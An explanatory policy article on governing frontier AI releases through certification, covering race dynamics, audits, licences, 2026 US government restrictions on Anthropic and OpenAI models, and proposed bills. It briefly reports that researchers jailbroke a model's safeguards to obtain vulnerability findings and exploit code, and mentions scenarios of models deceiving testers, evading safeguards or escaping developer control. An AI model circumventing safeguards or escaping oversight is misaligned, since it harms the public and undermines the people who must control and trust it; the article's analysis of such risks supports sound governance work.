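# Moving from an AI Race to Certified Deployment

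## What an AI race is and what certified deployment would mean

An AI race is a competition among companies, and among the states that host them, to build and release more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Under certified deployment, a proposed way of governing that competition, a developer could put a powerful system into use only after an outside body had found that the system met a set standard. Roughly the same rule applies to passenger aircraft and new medicines, but mostly not to the most capable AI models. In the United States, developers have ordinarily decided for themselves when to release their models, although in 2026 the federal government began to intervene in individual releases without a statute setting out how.

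The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly ahead. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

### What the companies compete for

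The most obvious prize in an AI race is revenue. Businesses that want software written or contracts read tend to buy the most capable model, and a developer a few weeks ahead can sign customers who will be hard to win back with a later, better-tested product. Revenue, or the promise of it, attracts capital, which pays for the chips needed for the next model. The few researchers who know how to train such models like to work where the chips are. Each of these gains helps secure the others, so a developer that falls behind may fear losing much more than a few weeks' sales. Governments also have a stake in the race. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market.

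Suppose a developer called Alder has finished training a model. Its safety staff want eight weeks to find out whether the model can break into company networks without human help. Alder's managers then hear that a rival will release a comparable model in five weeks. If Alder waits, it will lose customers, and the rival's model will be released anyway. So the managers allow four weeks. The rival's managers, who have heard rumours about Alder, also shorten their safety testing. This is a race dynamic, in which each developer cuts safety work or the time for it because it expects rivals to do the same. It can happen even if nobody is reckless and everyone would prefer to take the eight weeks.

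OpenAI is a real but imperfect example. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that the company repeatedly reorganised its safety teams as commercial pressures grew. They also cite Meta disbanding its Responsible AI team and Microsoft closing its Ethics & Society division. But reorganising a team is different from shortening a test, and the paper, which argues for certification, does not link any of these decisions to a rival's release date. It is easier to accept the paper's narrower claim that a company can shrink or move a safety team while outsiders see very little of it.

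Employees of AI developers provide better evidence that the companies feel trapped. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They would have less reason to ask for this if they thought their own company could safely slow down alone. In the same month Sen. Schiff's office (2026) announced a bill that would let companies coordinate on delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk models if they gave written notice first. Without such a law, rivals who agree to hold back a product risk legal action under competition law.

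### Promises, audits, certificates and licences

Several arrangements could have an outsider review Alder's release before it goes ahead. People often confuse these arrangements in public debate. They differ most in what happens if the outsider objects.

Under a voluntary commitment, Alder promises to test its model but decides for itself what to do with the results. If they are bad, it can delay the release, or it can release the model anyway and accept the criticism. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary commitment. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on what models do, internal teams that verify those controls, third-party auditors, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits. The accord has no formal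 enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

An audit is an outside check of whether a developer did what it promised or what the law requires. If Alder had published a plan for eight weeks of testing and stopped after four, an auditor would report the gap. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model may go on sale, and by then it might have been on sale for months. Alder could also pass its audit with a dangerous model if its plan was weak and it followed that plan. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The published terms don't require a company to hold back a model until that auditor is satisfied.

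Certification concerns the system rather than the developer's conduct. It is a finding by a body other than the developer that a specified system meets a stated standard. If the assessor (an organisation that examines AI systems or developers) finds that Alder's model falls short, Alder gets no certificate. Certification alone has no further consequence, and some advocates want none. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see certification mainly as a signal to the market. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so a seller who paid for quality cannot charge for it. They argue that disclosure does not solve this problem, because a company that documents its model's weaknesses gives useful material to plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that stays silent does not. They cite a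 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

A certificate that customers can ignore helps only as far as they care about it. A firm that buys Alder's model to write software bears none of the loss when a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. The stronger proposal is a certified-deployment regime, a set of rules under which a developer may put a covered system into use only while the system holds a valid certificate. If Alder's model is refused a certificate, Alder can't put it on the market until it fixes the fault. The same rules bind Alder's rival, so Alder's managers no longer have to assume that the other company will go ahead with four weeks of testing.

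A licence, by contrast, is a public authority's permission for a company or an assessor to carry on an activity. Alder could hold a licence to develop frontier models and still fail to win a certificate for this one. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act keeps the two separate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company would need a charter, renewable every ten years, to operate, and its high-risk systems would need federal approval as well. Refusing the charter would close the business, a much more severe measure than blocking one model.

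Approval regulation forbids a product until a public authority permits it. It coincides with certified deployment when that authority issues the certificate, but not when the law accepts a private assessor's finding. American writers confusingly call all of this "licensing". Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, imagined Microsoft obtaining a licence for its data centres, OpenAI obtaining a licence to train a model in them, and OpenAI then applying again to deploy the finished model. The last permission works as an approval because it applies to a particular system. Smith wanted all three because a check at deployment comes too late if a foreign state has already stolen the model from a badly secured computing cluster.

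### The five parts of a regime

Any certified-deployment regime needs a rule for which systems it covers, a standard they must meet, a body that judges whether they meet it, a penalty for releasing a system without a certificate, and a way to withdraw certificates. Each part involves a choice that is easy to miss and could decide whether the regime works.

A rule can cover companies based on their size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework, published by Anthropic in June 2026, that would cover only companies that build very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Coverage could instead depend on what a model can do, which is more closely tied to the danger but harder to establish before testing. The rule must also define when an altered model counts as a new one.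 If Alder retrains its model a month after certification, the old finding may no longer describe the model customers are using.

The standard has to be set before a model is judged, so that Alder and its rival both know what they must show. It also has to assign the burden of proof. Under the draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, the government could halt a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and very large, meaning losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The harm would also have to come through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge. A model would therefore be released unless somebody could prove it dangerous, whereas under certification it would be held back until somebody found that it met the standard. When the evidence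 is poor, as it often will be with a new kind of model, the model would be released under the bill but not under certification.

The judging body may be a public agency or a government-licensed private assessor. Either way, the law must specify what happens if a review is late. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that one bill now in the House would let a developer deploy if the government missed its own review deadline. An understaffed agency would then end up clearing models it had never finished examining.

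Penalties matter because developers can make money by releasing early. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). That penalty backs duties to disclose and report, but it gives a sense of scale. A developer with $500 million a year in AI revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, and a $1 million daily fine would take most of that. A developer with ten times the revenue could treat the same fine as a cost of doing business.

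Withdrawal is necessary because a test before release shows only how a system behaves at that time. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that users apply systems in unanticipated ways and that many harms appear only in use. If Alder's model breaks into a network in its third month on sale, somebody must be able to suspend the certificate, and Alder must be able to switch the model off. Alder could not switch off an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them.

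Some of these parts appeared in Washington in 2026 without the others. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center calls this de facto licensing. A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases (reproduced in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

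The government had shown that it could pull a model and that a developer would wait when asked, so a penalty and a means of withdrawal existed in some form. The other elements of certification were missing or not public. The administration had still not published its testing framework in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that nobody can tell which agency judges whether companies have kept their commitments, or by what threshold. Cato and the Center for American Progress seldom agree about regulation, which makes their shared objection more persuasive. Under such an arrangement, Alder would know that somebody could stop its release, but not what it had to prove or to whom.

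Moving from there to a working regime would be what scholars of technology call a sociotechnical transition, in which technology, firms, rules and habits change together.

### The position in December 2026

No US law makes a certificate a condition of release. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's survey of the field. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Several bills in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR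 Act, would require approval before any covered release. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, and Trump still prefers what he calls self-policing. The leading companies have all accepted outside auditors by signing the accord, so they now disagree mainly about who should decide. Anthropic's draft would give a judge the power to halt a model. AP reports that it is still unclear how much authority the other companies would concede to an outsider.

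There are four main positions on how to respond to that gap. The Trump administration favours voluntary testing and disclosure, with no required certificate. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would rely on private assessors under government supervision. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, want a public agency that tests models itself and can block a release. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would stop advanced development until a regulator is ready. Their bill, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would also bar the release of superintelligence. Some proposals mix these positions, such as the MONITOR Act, which combines required approval with private assessors.

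The disputes among them come down to six questions:

- Can rules change the incentive to race?
- Are present tests good enough to support a certificate?
- Should the certificate cover only release, or also training and the use of a model inside the company that built it?
- Can assessors be independent of the developers they examine, and can there be enough of them?
- Can one country's regime survive foreign rivals and open-weight models?
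- How did other industries come to require certification, and in what order could AI follow?

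## Voluntary testing and disclosure, without a required certificate

The Trump administration would leave the decision to release a model with the company that built it. Officials may ask to test the model first, and state law may require the company to publish what it knows about the risks, but no outside body has to approve the model before customers get access. Federal policy has, at least on paper, left this decision to companies since Trump's first day back in office, when he rescinded a Biden-era rule that had required AI companies to submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

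### The case against a required certificate

Some critics of licensing doubt that anyone can yet write tests good enough to base a certificate on. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers learn what safety requires mainly by watching large numbers of people use a model. Nobody could have designed today's cybersecurity practices when software was new, he says, and a standard written in June 2026 might be irrelevant by September. OpenAI acknowledges in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its own tests cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. But weak tests are also a reason to hesitate before giving a model to hundreds of millions of people. Ball's argument supports early release only if the resulting mistakes are small enough to correct.

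Delay has drawbacks too. Ball notes that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of review leaves less time to do so. OpenAI adds that delay harms users, including the security staff who need the best tools to find flaws before attackers do. Trump's main concern is the American lead over China. In May he cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of his AI order because, as Fortune (2026) reported, he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way" of that lead. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) had already called for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape".

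In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), the center's Kristian Stout praises the administration for rejecting mandatory licensing. But he warns that even a voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that favours incumbents and gives future administrations leverage over developers. A large company can keep lawyers and a testing team for such a process far more easily than a start-up can.

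The last argument is that companies already have good reasons to avoid disasters. The White House accord of September 2026 makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, signed it and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A developer whose model wrecked a payment network would lose customers, but it would not necessarily bear the losses of everyone who relied on the network, so its own interest justifies less caution than the public interest does.

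### Disclosure laws in California and New York

States have imposed legal duties on developers without giving anyone the power to hold back a model. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue face heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

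California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including when the developer fails to follow its own framework. If Alder cut short the testing promised in its framework, it would now be breaking the law, though it could still avoid that risk by promising less testing.

New York's RAISE Act uses broadly the same thresholds and also requires a published safety framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue. A company might file its reports on time to avoid such fines, but it is unlikely to give up a launch.

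### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's main contribution is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days.

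The order's tests concern only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a shift from the AI safety concerns of Biden's order, such as aligning systems with human values, to protecting AI and other systems from threats such as cyberattacks.

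Readers of the order disagreed about how voluntary it was. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration, after briefly considering licensing, still had little interest in regulating the industry. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) focused more on the order's classified benchmarks and government-run review window, and saw the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

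The legal text allows both readings. Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer covers only what "this section" authorises. It denies agencies a new licensing power under the order but doesn't remove the powers they already had. Section 5 expressly preserves those powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break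 Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way around some of them. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one. On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The administration then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models, Fortune (2026) reported. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

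The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The Act allows the Commerce Department to inform a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but Just Security found no precedent for a letter this broad.

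The two sides give different accounts of the hours before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the government had warned Anthropic about the flaw and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks, whose account Fortune (2026) also reported, said the administration acted reluctantly and wanted Fable back on general release as soon as possible. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Without a published order or a hearing, outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

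The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company. On June 26, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI judged the model to be below the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. It described its cooperation as voluntary and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

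Also on June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding work. Anthropic also found that every older and weaker model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. These are the company's own results, but if they are right, the order removed a product to contain an ability that attackers could get elsewhere. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) gives July 9 as the date of GPT-5.6's general launch.

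### An approval regime with no published standard

Ball had argued from the day Trump signed the order that its voluntary programme would in practice make approval before release compulsory. By late June he thought events had proved him right. He complained mainly that nobody, including the officials granting approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He doubted that they could write a good standard soon. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models, had lost a new director within days of hiring him, and its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Ball predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until a standard existed.

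Ball had a stake in the outcome. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) had announced on June 18 that he would start at the company on July 6, although he wrote that his post did not represent OpenAI's views. His prediction also proved too strong, since both companies received approval within three weeks. But they received it without a published standard, so the next developer could not tell which of their concessions had mattered. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported, but that description gave a rival's engineers little basis for designing a test.

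The administration has a serious answer. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Ball accepts that the security concerns are legitimate. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of adequate safeguards, not because the government had suddenly decided to be stricter. Both restrictions ended sooner than the 30 days that the order allows for voluntary testing. If the administration had waited for Congress to write a procedure, it could not have acted in June.

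This justifies some power to intervene, but it is less convincing as a defence of keeping the criteria hidden. Officials may need to keep test questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass them, but they could still publish the required result and the procedure for challenging a refusal. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear the government could favour some companies over others without criteria or an appeal. Some observers had already suspected that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The request to OpenAI makes such targeting less likely, though OpenAI got to discuss its limits before launch, while Anthropic lost a product already on sale.

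Without a required certificate, most developers are free to release their models, because those models are not capable enough to worry the security agencies. The few companies at the frontier can't count on that freedom. Anthropic did what the voluntary approach asks, including testing with the government before release, and still lost its model three days after launch. Both Anthropic and OpenAI would accept some constraint if they knew what it was. Anthropic has since called for a statutory process through which the government could block unsafe deployments on clear technical grounds, and OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process".

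However, a certificate alone would not have protected them. If Congress required one but left export-control powers as they are, the Commerce Department could still pull a certified model the next day. Congress could instead let developers release models without a certificate, and require any emergency order to follow published criteria, include written reasons and allow a quick appeal. That would address much of Ball's complaint, but not the objection of those who want somebody other than the developer to find a model safe before the public gets it.

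### What the administration did next

The 60 days for building the voluntary framework ran out at the start of August. That same week, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to settle how the reviews would work. Nolan (2026) reported that the government was keeping the resulting rulebook private and that smaller AI labs were unhappy about it. A rulebook that only some firms have seen gives large firms a more direct advantage than the one opponents say certification would give them.

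The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Its four steps are internal controls, an internal check on them, an outside audit and oversight by a board committee. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and are meant to stop models from unintentionally breaking into computer systems. They apply during training as well as deployment, so the accord addresses risks that a check at release would miss. But it provides for no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's auditor could pass a model that another's would fail. If the auditor finds a fault, the company's own board is responsible for fixing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amazon founder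 Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The signatories agreed that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Even then, the steps would govern only what companies do, so the Commerce Department could still issue another order like the one of June 12.

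## Private assessors under government supervision

The developers that lost or delayed a product in June 2026 wanted to know in advance what they had to show, and to whom. Supporters of private assessment would address this by having government set the result it wants and supervise private organisations that examine the developers. The idea appeals to people who trust neither a company's promises nor a federal agency's ability to keep up with the technology. But most of the laws and bills that borrow from it would not make a developer wait for an assessor's approval before releasing a model.

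### Regulatory markets

The idea comes mainly from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) set out the design. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark urged governments to add it quickly to their options for governing AI.

A government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. It then licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profit organisations. Alder, the imaginary developer, has to hire one of them, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulator decides how to supervise Alder. It might write rules and send inspectors, as a government agency would, or build software to monitor Alder's model for dangerous uses. If Alder breaks the rules, the regulator can penalise it. Officials check whether the regulator's clients are achieving the outcome,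 and if they aren't, the regulator can lose its licence.

Alder could hire whichever regulator asks the least of it. To prevent this, the 2020 paper proposes that regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how far they achieve public goals, which government sets for all of them. That works if officials can measure the outcome. If an AI system makes billing errors in hospitals, a lax regulator's clients will have a visibly bad record within months. The outcome is harder to measure for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because an attack may never happen, or may happen only once. Until it does, a lax regulator and a careful one could have identical records. Officials would therefore have to judge the regulators' tests directly, which takes much of the expertise that the design was supposed to let them do without. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets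 will not work in all circumstances.

### Legal protection in exchange for a certificate

Dean Ball, who later criticised the unpublished standard behind the June approvals, had suggested a voluntary version the year before. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes to attract developers by protecting them from tort claims, in which someone who has been harmed seeks compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the harm. If a criminal used Alder's model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner might sue Alder for failing to take reasonable care. A judge and jury, probably with no technical training, would then decide what care Alder should have taken.

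Ball thinks this is a poor way to set safety standards. A fraud victim can't sue the telephone company over a fraudster's calls, and he argues that AI will be as basic to other activities as the telephone is. Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and almost any misuse of general intelligence is foreseeable in some sense.

Under his plan, a legislature would create a commission to license technically credible private bodies that are independent of the industry. Alder could apply to one of these bodies, which would publish its security and safety standards, certify that Alder met them and audit Alder once a year. While certified, Alder would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that immunity if it acted recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body found that it no longer met the standards. Alder would remain liable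 for its own use of a model, including if the model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers.

The commission would re-examine each private body periodically and could revoke its licence for negligence. Every company that body had certified would then lose its protection. Ball intends this to discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient body, since one careless client could expose the others to lawsuits. He admits that this is a blunt penalty. A commission might tolerate a poor assessor for a long time if revoking its licence meant stripping three leading developers of their protection at once.

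The certificate would also cover the company rather than a particular model. Ball prefers this because developers already update their models almost weekly, so a finding about one version soon goes out of date. But a hospital would learn from Alder's certificate only that the company had met a standard of care, not that anyone had found the new model safe to use there.

If Alder failed the assessment or never applied, it could still release its model and face the ordinary risk of being sued. Ball sees this as an advantage because private governance would have to prove more attractive to companies than the existing legal system. But it does little to stop a race, since a rival could skip certification, release its model after four weeks of testing and accept the legal risk. Immunity is also least effective as an incentive when it covers the worst disasters. Claims far larger than a company's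 assets would bankrupt it regardless of their exact size, so its managers may already ignore losses beyond that point. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the immunity to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

### The Hassabis plan for a standards body

The most prominent proposal of 2026 came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. On July 14, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for a US standards body funded mostly by the industry and supervised by the federal government. The body would regulate his own company and its main rivals, and passing a test would eventually become compulsory.

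The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests related to national security. Hassabis proposes that the body update the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

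Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could also cover foreign and open-weight models, while models below the frontier would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Compulsory tests would be certified deployment in the full sense, but Hassabis doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If that decision needed the developers' consent, the voluntary stage could last indefinitely.

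In his essay, Demis Hassabis asks only that the board include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he envisions a majority of independent members, with seats for industry and government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Both think someone outside the company should eventually be able to block a release.

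### Where FINRA gets its force

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American brokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses people who work in the business and charges its members fees. Its power comes from a federal law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association. In practice that association is FINRA, so a broker it expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

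Without such a law, an AI standards body could publish test results, but a developer that disliked them could leave. Congress would have to make passing the tests a condition of release and choose an agency to oversee the body, as the SEC oversees FINRA. FINRA also offers no precedent for the main power the body would need, which is to test products before release. It supervises how brokers behave and doesn't test each share or bond before they sell it.

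FINRA's experience doesn't settle how to handle secrets, either. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body that held every leading developer's unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and his co-authors would have a small group with security clearances, inside the intelligence community, use what the government knows about threats to sharpen the tests, without letting the government write them. Before the first classified finding arrives, they want rules on what the public, the developer and cleared officials may each see. They would also tie each developer's funding for the body to a multi-year promise of access to the developer's models, including those it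 uses only internally. Today a company grants access release by release and can withdraw it.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to make a more basic objection, that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. This objection is weaker against a body whose rules a public agency must approve than against one that answers only to its members. Hassabis wants federal oversight but has not said how much control it would involve.

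The administration considered the plan. Days after Hassabis published it, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that officials were weighing an independent regulator to vet models with industry input. Nguyen and colleagues add that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal. Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, but as far as public reports show, nobody had set it up by early December. The White House accord of September instead let each company hire its own auditor.

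The Long-Term Stock Exchange has since tried to use the SEC's existing powers. On December 1 it filed proposed standards with the SEC that would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). A stock exchange can discipline its listed companies, but it has no authority over a developer that stays private or lists elsewhere.

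### State bills and the Illinois law

California legislators considered private assessment in two 2025 bills. SB 813 closely resembled Ball's design. Its original version would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Certification was voluntary, so a developer whose model failed could still release it, but without the legal benefit.

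AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and give the public a way to report their misconduct. The register might help Alder's customers tell a competent auditor from a bad one, but it would give the auditor no power over Alder's release.

Illinois has gone further by enacting SB 315. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that developers will face annual independent compliance audits under the law from 2028. Because the audits are scheduled by year and not by launch, Alder could release three models between audits, and the auditor might examine its compliance only after customers had been using all three for months.

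### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal version is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers before it.

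| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
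| Very large frontier developer | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The yearly auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, judges whether that framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. The verifier assesses models the developer uses internally as well as those it sells. A new under secretary of commerce would license verifiers after reviewing their methods and independence from the industry.

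The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Verifiers might disagree about whether faster drug research is worth a small chance that the model helps somebody release a pathogen. The under secretary can set minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill doesn't specify the number or probability of deaths that a given benefit could justify.

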